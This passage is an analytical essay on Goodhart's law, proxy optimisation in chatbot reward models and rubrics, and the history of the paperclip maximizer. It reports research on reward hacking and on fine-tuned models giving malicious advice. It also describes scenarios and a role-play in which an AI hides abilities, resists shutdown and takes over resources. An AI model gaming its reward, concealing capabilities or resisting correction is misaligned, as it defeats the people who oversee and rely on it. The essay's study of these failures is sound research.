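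Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of this critique and is "rather more general", because it also covers the officials. Once they have set a target, they want to be seen to meet it, so they may change their own behaviour or let the people they regulate manipulate the figures.

Goodhart eventually published a deeper analysis in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). In its model, a statistician fits a prediction formula, such as a lender's credit-scoring formula, to honest data and then makes it public. Later applicants know the formula and can, with some effort, doctor their figures, so their scores come out too high. If the lender knows how much effort doctoring takes, it can work out how much doctoring to expect and correct the formula until the predictions are right again. Applicants still doctor their figures but no longer gain anything by it. In this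 model the regularity collapses only for a lender who fails to allow for people's reactions, which fits "will tend to collapse" much better than "ceases to be a good measure". Hennessy and Goodhart quote the law in its 1975 wording.

### From money to examinations

Hoskin made the decisive change in a 1996 book chapter on accountability. He stated Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure", and wrote that people were coming to recognise it as one of the overriding laws of the age. He dropped the regularity, the words "tend to" and any mention of money, but kept Goodhart's name, so this is already a folklore version by the definition used here.

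Strathern's *Improving ratings* (1997) is about audit in universities, by which she meant the official scrutiny of their teaching, research and administration. Her famous sentence comes just before an example about degree results. She wrote that the more people come to expect a 2.1 (an upper second, the second-highest class of British degree), "the poorer it becomes as a discriminator of individual performances". She then reported that Hoskin "describes this as 'Goodhart's law'", after Goodhart's observation that attempts to control money lead people to invent other devices for keeping it flexible.

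So Strathern did not attribute the sentence to Goodhart. She credited Hoskin with calling the idea Goodhart's law, and her fifteen references include Hoskin's chapter but nothing by Goodhart. The wording is hers and slightly milder than Hoskin's, since a measure can stop being good without becoming bad.

Her example also differs from Goodhart's. An employer can learn something about each student from a 2.1 if four in ten get one, but very little if nine in ten do, whether the examiners have become lenient or the students have learned more. If the students have learned more, the degree class still accurately measures what they know but no longer distinguishes between them. Goodhart's targets failed because two things that used to move together stopped doing so, and that need not happen in her example.

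Quotations of the law leave out Strathern's next sentence, which begins with "However". In it, she wrote that targets that seem measurable become "enticing tools for improvement". She wanted to explain why institutions keep adopting such targets. Following Hoskin, she traced the habit to written examinations and to a confusion of "is" with "ought", in which a record of how people have performed becomes a standard they have to meet.

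The popular sentence is in some ways closer to the American psychologist Donald Campbell than to Goodhart. Campbell's law is that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort whatever it was meant to monitor. In 1976 Campbell applied this to schools, writing that test scores lose their value as indicators when they become the goal of teaching. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, thinks Campbell probably had the idea first. Manheim usefully distinguishes Campbell's concern, people who exploit a metric, from Goodhart's, a statistical inference that breaks down when the rules change. But he also treats the popular sentence as a paraphrase of both men by "Mary" Strathern, whose first name is Marilyn and whose references don't include Campbell.

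Goodhart does not object to the popular version of his law, though he has not claimed to have written it. In his encyclopedia entry, he credits Strathern with having "restated the same concept", so he does not share the complaint that her sentence betrays his idea. He also mentions Hoskin's chapter "as noted in Wikipedia", citing Wikipedia for part of the history of his own law.

### Two papers and a second wording

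A writer who wants to cite the original has to choose between two papers, "Monetary Relationships: A View from Threadneedle Street" and "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience". *A Select Bibliography of Published Research by the Reserve Bank of Australia* lists both in the first volume of the bank's *Papers in Monetary Economics*. People cite either. For example, Young (2025), in *Goodhart's law or duck shoving*, a blog post about hospital waiting times, lists "Monetary Relationships".

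The correct source is "Problems of Monetary Management". A footnote in the Reserve Bank's bibliography identifies it as the first paper to refer to the law, and Hennessy and Goodhart cite it too. The conference took place in 1975 and the bibliography dates the volumes to 1976, but nearly everyone, including Goodhart, dates the paper to 1975. The volumes contain revised versions of seven conference papers plus two additional ones, so the printed sentence may not be exactly what Goodhart said in Sydney.

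The other puzzle is that Hartmann and colleagues quote a different form of the law from page 96 of Goodhart's 1984 book, *Monetary Theory and Practice*: "whenever a government seeks to rely on" a previously observed regularity for control purposes, "that regularity will collapse". This version is narrower than the 1975 sentence because it mentions only governments, and more definite because it omits "tend to".

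The other wording is probably a paraphrase that somebody later put in quotation marks. Goodhart's encyclopedia entry recommends the 1984 book as the best place to find the "tend to" sentence, and McIntyre, relying on a Bank of England web page, places Goodhart's statement of the law on page 96 as well. Goodhart is unlikely to have stated his law in two different ways on one page. However, Hartmann and colleagues thank him for suggestions on the introduction in which the other wording appears, so he either missed it or didn't mind it.

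### The misattribution in AI papers

The popular sentence now appears in AI research with the 1975 paper cited as its source. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025), Feather, Khosla and colleagues propose that an artificial model of the brain should have to match both behaviour and the activity inside real brains, about as closely as one brain matches another. They expect critics to object that researchers will simply try to raise the score. They call this objection Goodhart's law and quote Strathern's sentence but cite "Goodhart, 1975", which is a *quotation error*, a citation whose source does not support the claim attached to it.

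Other writers avoid the error. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, introduce the same sentence as an adage, which is fair because most people now call it "Goodhart's law". *Hidden goals*, a column in Internal Auditor, goes further, separating "Goodhart's Law" from "Strathern's Law" and giving the right wording for each. It still leaves out Hoskin, who had turned the law into a claim about measures a year before Strathern did.

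Feather and colleagues answer the objection partly by pointing out that scores for matching brains have not shot up. In several areas they have levelled off or fallen, and the largest gains came from general advances in AI. The objection is more specific in Goodhart's own wording, which raises the possibility that high scores stop going with being brain-like once researchers start choosing models for their scores. Scores that have levelled off don't rule this out, because they may only show that nobody has yet found a way to push them up, in which case the relationship has not been under much pressure. The point about general advances is a better reply, since it suggests that the scores rose when the models improved for other reasons. A careful critic could raise the same problem using Strathern's wording, so the wrong citation does this argument little damage, but Goodhart's 1975 sentence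 makes the gap in the reply easier to see.

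## Does a measure always fail once it becomes a target?

Strathern's sentence allows no exceptions, so taken literally it is false. Some measures keep serving the goal however hard people select for them. Others help only up to a point, and a few do harm. The outcome depends largely on how the measure errs at extreme values, which the slogan omits.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divided the failures of proxies into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial ones.

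*Regressional* failure happens because selecting for high scores also selects for luck. Suppose a company hires the ten applicants with the highest test scores. Some of the ten are very able and some had a lucky day, so as a group they are less able than their scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure can avoid this. The company has still hired better people than it would have by choosing at random, so in this simple form the only unavoidable mechanism leaves the measure useful.

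In an *extremal* failure, the relationship between the measure and the goal changes at extreme values. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so predictions of storm damage based on it will be good in ordinary weather but poor in a hurricane.

A *causal* failure comes from the user's own intervention. An engineer who relies on a model of wind speeds may build so many windmills in one place that the windmills change the wind there. Majka and colleagues found a similar danger in machine learning, where a system that learns without accounting for cause and effect can make the proxy diverge from the goal.

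*Adversarial* failures happen only when other people have goals of their own. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant call "supposed", the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Goodhart's banks resemble the cobra breeders, since they and their customers reacted to a policy. His case is also partly causal, because the central bank's action set off the reaction. Regressional and extremal failures don't require anyone to react. Manheim and Garrabrant say in a footnote that their categories don't match what was originally discussed. Goodhart's 1975 sentence is broad enough to cover a chatbot that exploits a faulty scoring system, but his evidence was about people moving money.

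### When the goal keeps rising

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, tested the slogan in a very simple model:

M = G + e.

Suppose there is a large set of options, such as job applicants or possible answers from a chatbot. Each has a true value G, which nobody can see, and a score M, which differs from G by an error e. Optimising means discarding every option that scores below a threshold m, and optimising harder means raising m. The average G of the surviving options shows how good they are, and the correlation between G and M among them shows whether the score still helps to tell better options from worse ones.

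Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sorted the possible results into four outcomes.

| Outcome | Correlation among survivors as m rises | Average goal as m rises |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Fades to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | No condition | Stays below some level short of the maximum |
| Strong | No condition | Approaches its minimum |

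El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "weak" and "strong" differently a year earlier. They called the law weak when the correlation was near zero and strong when it was negative, so a case can be strong in one paper and weak in the other.

Suppose that G and e are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, with variance 4 for the goal and 1 for the error. The scores then have variance 5, four-fifths of which comes from the goal. On average, the goal therefore accounts for four-fifths of a high score. For large m, the average goal among the survivors is about 0.8m, which grows without limit as m increases.

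The correlation, by contrast, starts at 0.89 and falls toward zero as the threshold m rises. The surviving scores bunch together just above the threshold, with a standard deviation of about 5/m, but the part of G that cannot be predicted from the score keeps a variance of 0.8. The correlation is therefore about 0.8 × (5/m) ÷ √0.8, or 4.5/m. These formulas are for large m. At m = 10, which only about one option in 260,000 reaches, the exact figures are 8.4 for the average goal and 0.37 for the correlation.

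In this benign case, the popular sentence is true only of the correlation. The measure gets steadily worse at separating the best options from the nearly best, but choosing by it still gets people more of what they care about. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this only a "very weak" Goodhart's law because the correlation falls so slowly.

The result also holds under some kinds of dependence between goal and error. If the two jointly follow a bell curve, and measure and goal are positively correlated to begin with, then by the formula in Majka and El-Mhamdi's paper the average goal grows in proportion to m, so the measure never turns harmful.

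### When it stops rising, or falls

A high score can come from a high value of the goal or from a large error. If the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve, and the goal is light-tailed, then an option with an enormous score is most likely ordinary on the goal and has one enormous error.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved that if such an error is independent of the goal, the average goal among the survivors eventually returns to what it was before any selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average climbs well above 0.5, then drops sharply back towards it. The correlation turns negative on the way, so this is a strong law by their definition but a weak one by the 2025 table.

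The exponential distribution lies between these extremes, with a tail thicker than a bell curve's but thinner than a power law's. With this kind of error, the average goal levels off. If the goal again lies between 0 and 1 and the error averages 0.1, it levels off at about 0.9, and further selection neither helps nor hurts. A heavy tail in the goal can help. When both goal and error follow power laws and the goal has the thicker tail, the correlation among the survivors approaches 1.

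A user who knows only the initial correlation between a measure and the goal cannot tell whether stricter selection will backfire. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that if the error follows a power law and the initial correlation is 0.9, selecting less than the top 49 per cent may be counterproductive. In the bell-curve example, the correlation also started at about 0.9, but stricter selection never became counterproductive.

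For the goal to fall below where it started, goal and error have to depend on each other. Suppose the tutoring program leaks answers and the pupils who understand least make the most use of them. The very highest marks may then belong to pupils who have learned nothing. Majka and El-Mhamdi built a mathematical case of this sort, in which the goal averages 1 before selection and large errors occur mostly where the goal is small. For large m, the average goal among the survivors is about

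(η/m)^(b−1),

where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a thinner tail. With η = 1 and b = 3, a threshold of 100 leaves an average goal of 0.0001. With b = 4 it leaves a millionth. Thinner tails make this case *worse*, which is the reverse of what the independent cases would lead one to expect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also constructed an example in which the average goal falls without limit, even though the error averages zero at every level of the goal.

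All these results assume a fixed set of options and a threshold that rises indefinitely, whereas real training changes the system that produces the options and eventually stops. Nobody in the model reacts to being measured. The distributions were also chosen partly because their integrals could be solved, and Kwa and colleagues concede that independence of goal and error "seems to be violated in practice". The theorems refute the slogan as a universal claim, since one counterexample is enough for that, but they don't show which case a given AI system falls under.

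### Reward models

Developers train chatbots partly by asking people which of two answers is better. Because collecting these judgments is slow and expensive, developers train a second program, the *reward model*, to predict them, and then train the chatbot to score highly on it. The reward model is a proxy for what people prefer.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a chatbot pursues such scores too far. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model played the people and smaller reward models learned from its choices. The researchers then either trained the chatbot with reinforcement learning or had it write many answers and kept the one with the highest score. The gold score rose at first and later fell. When they picked the best of many answers, it followed

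R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the chatbot's answers have moved from its original ones. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and has vanished at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve to the best of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

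They concluded that simple regressional error could not explain the fall, because the gold score would then have kept rising. They attributed the fall mostly to extremal failure. For instance, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better because that was true of the answers it saw in training. The experiment's main limitation is that the gold standard was itself a model, so the results could not capture mistakes in people's judgement. They also thought their chatbots were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warned that the pattern might not hold for stronger ones.

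The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites these results as proof of the popular wording of Goodhart's law. They are better evidence against that wording, because the reward model was a useful target until gold scores peaked. Larger reward models and more data also raised gold scores.

Developers commonly penalise a chatbot for moving far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty alone cannot guarantee a good result if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, since a chatbot could then get an enormous average reward while barely changing and being no more useful than before. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores mostly looked close to a bell curve, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too.

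In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) examined what determines the height of the peak. Assuming that the true values follow a bell curve, they derived a limit on the gain from N comparisons between answers, which grows roughly as √(log N). They tested this with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a large model in place of people. The formula fitted the peaks closely, though for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm did nearly as well. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases √(log N) by only about 40 per cent, so collecting more data raises the peak slowly.

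Which answers a reward model misranks also matters. In the mathematical model in *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a reward model that correctly ranks only the best tenth of answers soon leads to nearly optimal results. One that reverses the order of the best answers looks acceptable under light training but ruins the chatbot as training continues. A reward model's accuracy over all answers is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a target.

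Many developers now replace the single score with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that another language model checks one by one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on medical questions with a weak grader and with a strong one. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. With the weak grader, the model's HealthBench score peaked at training step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong grader, the score was still rising when training ended.

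The strong grader solved only part of the problem. When other models compared answers without seeing the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent of prompts. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and very little penalised errors or padding. This is an outer alignment failure, since the grader applied the rubric fairly well but the rubric left out much of what makes an answer good. HealthBench may have missed the decline because its own rubrics also reward content more than they penalise errors or padding. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and all their judges were language models.

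The problem persists with newer graders. In *MetaRubric* (2026), the training reward rose while stricter judges' scores fell, even with GPT-5.4-mini as the grader, which sometimes gave credit for information that was absent. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same rise and decay on tasks unlike those used in training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the grader misjudged particular kinds of answer, and training moved the model towards them. This is closer to the dependent case, or to extremal failure. Heavy tails can't be the explanation, because the rubric score always lies between 0 and 1.

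### When people react

Goodhart's subject was how people respond to a policy. Nobody in these experiments does so, but the loan applicants in Hennessy and Goodhart's model do. Suppose one of an applicant's figures has weight β in the lender's published formula, and inflating it by a takes effort worth ½ca² points. The inflation adds βa to the score. An applicant who wants to maximize the added points minus the effort chooses a = β/c, which makes the score too high by β²/c. With β = 2 and c = 4, every applicant inflates the figure by 0.5 and gains one point for effort worth half a point.

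A lender who knows c can subtract one point from everybody's score. Even a naive lender would rank applicants correctly in this version, because everyone inflates by the same amount. If the effort required depends on the *percentage* change instead, people with larger true figures inflate them by more, and the lender has to reduce the weights in the formula. Applicants keep wasting effort in both versions because anyone who stopped would look worse than they are. The lender doesn't bear that effort, so it uses larger weights than would be best for everyone together.

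The correction also depends on the cost being the same for all applicants. Hennessy and Goodhart cite other economists' work in which the cost varies from person to person and the lender cannot remove the bias completely. A developer training a chatbot is usually in a worse position, because nobody knows all the tricks the chatbot might learn in training or how easily it would learn them.

### Which claims about AI the law can support

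For almost any proxy, a system that developers have selected for its high score will usually be worse than the score suggests, and a strong correlation between the proxy and the goal before training is weak evidence that heavy training will be safe.

One theorem comes close to a universal law. In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues called two reward functions *unhackable* if no change in behaviour raises one while lowering the other. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises their result as saying that two rewards are unhackable over all possible policies, including randomised ones, only if one of them is constant. The exception is a pair that ranks every policy identically. So for nearly every proxy, some change in behaviour raises the proxy while making the result worse by the real goal. It doesn't follow that training will find such a change, or find it before the developers stop.

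Anyone who claims that more training will make a particular system worse therefore needs evidence about how accurate its proxy is among the best answers, whether the proxy's errors are largest among the bad ones, and how far the training will go.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) try to make the case without such evidence. They argue that no training objective captures exactly what developers want, and that the theorems guarantee good outcomes only under narrow conditions. They conclude that strong failure "plausibly represents the default" under heavy optimisation, and they call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. But the proofs of strong failure also rest on narrow conditions. Majka and El-Mhamdi obtained theirs from one specially constructed error, and being unable to show that a proxy is safe does not prove that it belongs to the worst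 class.

Maier and colleagues have a stronger case when they say that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. Gao and colleagues could predict it within one experimental set-up but advised caution about going beyond it. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They compared how the model answers with and without seeing the rubric, and the two were most similar within 100 training steps of the true peak. This sign appears only around the peak, which is soon enough for a medical chatbot whose developers can return to an earlier saved version. Maier and colleagues worry about systems that would resist correction, which might make returning to an earlier version impossible. That worry needs a separate argument about what AI agents would want, because Goodhart's law doesn't address resistance.

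## What was the paperclip example meant to show?

The best-known imaginary machine that resists its makers is the paperclip maximizer, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. In the version most people hear, a factory owner tells an AI to make as many paperclips as it can, and it obeys so thoroughly that it turns the Earth into paperclips. Nick Bostrom himself published this version. People who know some of the history often call it a distortion, but the earliest surviving texts don't support their account, in which the example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded MIRI, and was about an AI that ends up with a goal nobody gave it.

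### The texts of 2003

On 11 March 2003 Yudkowsky wrote about hostile AIs on the Extropians mailing list, which was for enthusiasts of radical future technology. He said he would be less disturbed if he expected them to have any of the qualities under discussion, but he expected only "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this goal seems stupid to people only because they bring their "full moral architectures" to it. In the same thread he gave AIXI-tl, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for a reward-maximising agent, as an example of a system that would be hostile and superhumanly effective without being sentient. He mentioned the paperclips in passing and did not say how an AI might come to have that goal.

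Bostrom's paper of the same year, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, has two passages about paperclips. The first is in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from other technologies. Bostrom wrote there that a superintelligence could have a sole goal that is "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and that it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Just before this, he gave the opposite example of a superintelligence that wants only to serve humanity and has no wish to rebel. Both examples support his point that artificial minds need not share human motives, for better or worse.

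The later passage is part of a discussion of what could go wrong. Well-meaning programmers of a superintelligence might "make a big mistake in designing its goal system", and it could then transform the Earth, and then more and more of space, "into paperclip manufacturing facilities". Bostrom did not say what the mistake was, or that anybody had wanted paperclips. The factories in this version appear only at the end, as what the Earth turns into.

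The programmers' mistake is closer to an outer alignment failure than an inner one, though those terms came into use years later. Bostrom imagined a machine with a "clearly identified top goal" that its designers choose, and he did not discuss a training process that could produce some other goal. He also ended the paragraph by warning readers to be careful what they wish for, "because we might get it".

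The worry about a machine that takes orders too literally appears elsewhere in the paper, without paperclips. Bostrom suggested that people could ask a superintelligence to work out "the real intention of our request", which would reduce the danger from "infelicitous wording".

Later quotations sometimes run the two passages together. In *Examples of Superintelligence Risk*, the blogger jefftk joined them with an ellipsis, so that the arbitrary goal leads straight to the transformation of the Earth. He was looking for an example about which he could say "yes, I see how that could happen", and he found the ones he had seen "kind of silly". The ellipsis removed Bostrom's explanation of how it could happen, which was a mistake by the programmers. That half-sentence might not have satisfied jefftk, but people who read only the joined quotation can't tell that Bostrom offered any explanation.

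Readers who know the paper only for its paperclips may also be surprised that Bostrom concluded people should build superintelligence, "with great care, as soon as possible". He thought they would probably build it eventually anyway, and that it could protect them from other dangers, above all weapons made with advanced nanotechnology. Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology carries a 10 per cent risk of ending civilisation and superintelligence a 20 per cent risk. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both, and their chance is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, their chance is 80 per cent. That advantage disappears if hurrying raises the risk from superintelligence to 28 per cent, so quoting "as soon as possible" without "with great care" omits a condition the argument depends on.

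### Who thought of it first?

Yudkowsky's message is the earliest public mention of a paperclip-making AI that anyone seems to have found. Bostrom presented his paper more than four months later, at a conference in Baden-Baden between 28 July and 2 August 2003, and archived copies of his website suggest that he put it online between 29 July and 5 August. But people usually write conference papers well before the conference, so Bostrom may have thought of the example before March. He cited two of Yudkowsky's works on other points and credited nobody for the example.

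Yudkowsky's claim to the idea is fairly cautious. On a podcast in February 2018, he said, "As far as I know, it's me," and added that if the idea began on the mailing list that people had searched, he was the first to say "paperclips".

Yudkowsky and Bostrom had already disagreed about the claim that the paperclips illustrate, that a superintelligent being need not be moral. In an exchange on the Extropians list, which Yudkowsky (1998) quoted in a message that December, he expected superintelligent beings to be bound by any moral reasoning that was objectively right. Bostrom replied that he was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral". In a related message, Bostrom warned that people might build such beings "in the wrong way" and said that people would want them to be kind to humans. Yudkowsky answered that making sure of this would itself be immoral. By March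 2003 he had plainly changed his mind, since his paperclip AI is brilliant and has no morality at all. The exchange doesn't show who chose paperclips, but it does show that Bostrom defended the underlying idea in 1998, when Yudkowsky did not.

An older story has much the same plot. Someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, and it exterminates humanity while turning all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware. According to Alignment Forum's *Riemann hypothesis catastrophe*, the idea possibly comes from Marvin Minsky, and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* discusses it at more length. Bostrom's 2003 paper cites *Creating Friendly AI*. So regardless of who introduced the paperclips, Yudkowsky and Bostrom probably both knew a story in which a machine destroys people while carrying out their harmless request.

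### How the factory got in

The paperclip factory appears in chapter 8 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In the passage, quoted in Productivity Readers' blog summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), people build an AI to run a factory and make "maximizing the manufacture of paperclips" its final goal. It then turns the Earth into paperclips, followed by large parts of the observable universe. Bostrom used the example to illustrate infrastructure profusion, his term for an AI turning ever more of the world into equipment for pursuing its goal. John Danaher, summarizing the chapter for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, traces such failures to programmers making "even a minor error in specifying" the AI's "goal system".

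Bostrom gave a fuller version, set in a factory, in an interview with Ford in *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). The AI is "dumb initially". As it gets smarter, it runs the factory better, which pleases the owner. Eventually it is smart enough to see that it could make even more paperclips by taking control away from people. Bostrom called this "a cartoon example" and said that almost any other goal would do in place of paperclips.

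So the factory version is not folklore when someone credits it to Bostrom's book or this interview, but crediting it to his 2003 paper is a mild quotation error.

A common reply to the factory story is that the owner should have asked for a fixed number of paperclips. Bostrom answered this in the same chapter. Suppose an AI scores 1 if at least a million paperclips exist and 0 if they don't. After making what it believes are a million, it estimates a one-in-a-million chance that it miscounted, so its expected score if it stops is 0.999999. Recounting and replacing any missing paperclips might cut the chance of failure to one in a billion and raise the expected score to 0.999999999. The gain is tiny, but nothing else counts towards the score, so the AI keeps checking and builds better equipment for checking. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, makes the same point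 with ten paperclips.

Bostrom allowed exceptions for an AI with a special kind of motivation, or one whose goal penalises large effects on the world. A deadline would also help. If the goal counts only the paperclips that exist at midnight, nothing the AI does afterwards can change the total, although it could do a good deal of harm before then.

One version of the example does lack support in the text it cites. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* credits Bostrom's 2003 paper with an AI that wants to maximise the number of paperclips "in its collection". In a copy of the page on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, the AI might also earn money to buy paperclips. Bostrom's AI manufactures paperclips, and he didn't mention a collection or buying them. The collector also appears in a 2014 press report, CSER's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, which invokes Bostrom and then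 describes a machine that collects, buys and steals paperclips. Those details are closer to the wiki than to the 2003 paper, so the reporter may well have got them there. The change is harmless, since an AI that collects paperclips would want the Earth's metal as much as one that makes them.

### From paperclips to squiggles

Yudkowsky has called the factory AI "a silly idea" and "a distortion of the original example". In the same account, he describes a company that tries to teach a research AI something sensible, perhaps to obey human orders safely. The AI seems to learn it. The programmers notice several bad tendencies and suppress them, but another survives where they can't see it, and the AI begins to hide some of its abilities. It then remakes the world to satisfy a goal that grew out of some accident of its training. The best way to satisfy that goal with a given amount of matter might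 happen to be "a tiny molecular structure shaped roughly like a paperclip". Nobody in this story asked for paperclips. The account mentions TensorFlow, which Google released in November 2015, so Yudkowsky wrote it after the publication of Bostrom's book, which includes the factory version.

Yudkowsky gave a shorter version on Twitter in December 2018. He said the original idea was an "utter alignment failure" that leaves a superintelligence with a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them) that looks "randomly-rolled" to us. The objects it would make are tiny because matter is limited. If every object of the right shape scores one point, a gram of metal made into an ordinary paperclip scores about one, while a gram of carbon made into thousand-atom molecules scores about 5 × 10^19. He later said that size doesn't matter to his argument, and that solar-system-sized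 squiggles of nickel would be just as worthless. Asked for odds, he guessed that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on tiny squiggles, but said this could be off by a factor of ten or a hundred.

In October 2022 he complained on Twitter that people had misunderstood the example, brought up inner alignment, and called the usual lesson "false and not valuable". In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find the old email in which he "first talked about losing control of an AI's utility function".

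The wiki's editors adopted Yudkowsky's account. The revision history on the Alignment Forum shows that they first wrote "First described by Bostrom (2003)", then that the idea came up in conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom around 2003, and finally that Yudkowsky mentioned it first, on the Extropians list. They also changed "paperclip maximizer" to "squiggle maximizer" and added a historical note stating that "the originally intended lesson was of inner alignment failure". Somebody later qualified the note to say only that Yudkowsky "has since stated" this, which is an improvement because the note now reports what he said afterwards instead of making a claim about 2003.

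*Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, last edited on 5 April 2023, is a patchwork. It says that Yudkowsky first mentioned a "squiggle maximizer" on the Extropians list, but his March 2003 message is about paperclips. It still quotes Bostrom on turning Earth and space into manufacturing facilities, but its description no longer mentions him. The old name also remains in use on the same site. *Paperclip maximizer*, a page that Yudkowsky edited with others and that was updated in October 2025, defines the machine as an agent that does whatever it believes will lead to the most paperclips.

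Yudkowsky has also given an explanation of the example's original meaning that doesn't involve training. He says it is dangerous to hand the future to "just any superintelligence", because the outcome it likes best may be nearly worthless "even from the most cosmopolitan standpoint", meaning even to someone very open-minded about what has value. This fits his 2003 message well, since there he contrasted the paperclip AI with minds that would have had some merit and explained why its goal looks stupid to us. In the same spirit, Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an earlier copy of the page he edited, lists a definition of "paperclip" as a configuration of matter that we would find worthless from a very cosmopolitan perspective.

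Yudkowsky now says he intended a lesson about inner alignment, but a reader who had only the 2003 texts would not arrive at it. His message does not mention training, loss of control or molecules, and nothing in it suggests that the AI's makers had wanted something else. In Bostrom's paper the makers do get something wrong, but their mistake is in the design.

Yudkowsky may be remembering a different message. The one he offered to pay for is much more specific than the one that survives, and his passing mention of paperclips in March 2003 would make sense if he had explained the idea before. One later search of the archives of Extropians and SL4, a list he founded, found no earlier mention of paperclips. They first appear on SL4 in June 2004, when people already treated the example as familiar. Nobody appears to have collected the $200. An email could be missing from an archive, and a conversation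 would have left no trace, so his account could be true. But he gave it more than twelve years after the event, and the only evidence for it is his memory. Even if someone found the message, it would show what Yudkowsky meant but not that Bostrom had misunderstood him, because Bostrom never said he was repeating anybody's example.

### Three lessons in one example

The dispute about origins has confused three claims, each of which could be true without the others. The first is that a very capable system could have an arbitrary goal. The second is that people can give a system the wrong objective. The third is that a system can learn a goal that differs from the objective its makers trained it on.

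| Version | What the AI wants | How it came to want it |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's message, 2003 | An infinite number of paperclips | Not stated |
| Bostrom, 2003, earlier passage | As many paperclips as possible | Not stated |
| Bostrom, 2003, later passage | To manufacture paperclips | Programmers made a mistake in designing its goals |
| LessWrong Wiki, before the renaming | Paperclips in its collection | Not stated |
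| Bostrom's book, 2014 | As many paperclips as possible | People gave it that goal, to run a factory |
| Bostrom's interview with Ford, 2018 | As many paperclips as possible | People designed it to run a paperclip factory |
| Yudkowsky's later account | Tiny molecular shapes | Training went wrong in a way nobody noticed |

Every version in the table illustrates the claim about arbitrary goals, which Bostrom later developed into the orthogonality thesis. Trained models can provide only limited evidence for this claim, because it concerns what is possible for minds far more capable than people. A chatbot will plan for paperclips if someone asks. In an example from *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), a model told to think like a superintelligent, goal-directed agent proposed building an automated factory, defending it against attempts to shut it down,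 and then expanding. Influence functions estimate which training texts did most to produce an answer, and one text the paper shows alongside this plan is an essay about a computer game in which the player is a paperclip-making AI. The model could plan for a goal it had no reason to share, but it was playing a role that it had probably learned in part from retellings of the paperclip example.

A better test is whether a model still behaves well after a change that leaves its abilities largely intact. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards, when people asked it about unrelated topics, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans or gave malicious advice. It could still answer fluently, so ability at this level does not keep a model well behaved. The result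 does not show that the model had acquired a stable final goal, let alone an arbitrary one.

The evidence that a stated objective can be wrong is much stronger, and most of it comes from the experiments on chatbots and their scoring systems described earlier. Mahmoud and colleagues had the factory owner's problem on a small scale, because their rubric left out much of what makes a medical answer good. The experiments are not evidence for or against the end of the story, where the machine seizes the world's resources, because the worst these models did was write bad answers.

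Researchers have turned the factory version into a test for AI. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) puts a model in the position of an AI created to optimise paperclip production that has just realised it could use the whole planet. One possible answer is to convert all available matter, including humans. Another is to halt production and ask its creators what they meant, which is close to what Bostrom recommended in 2003. But a model may pick this answer only because it recognises a famous story, so its choice would be weak evidence of what it would do in a real factory.

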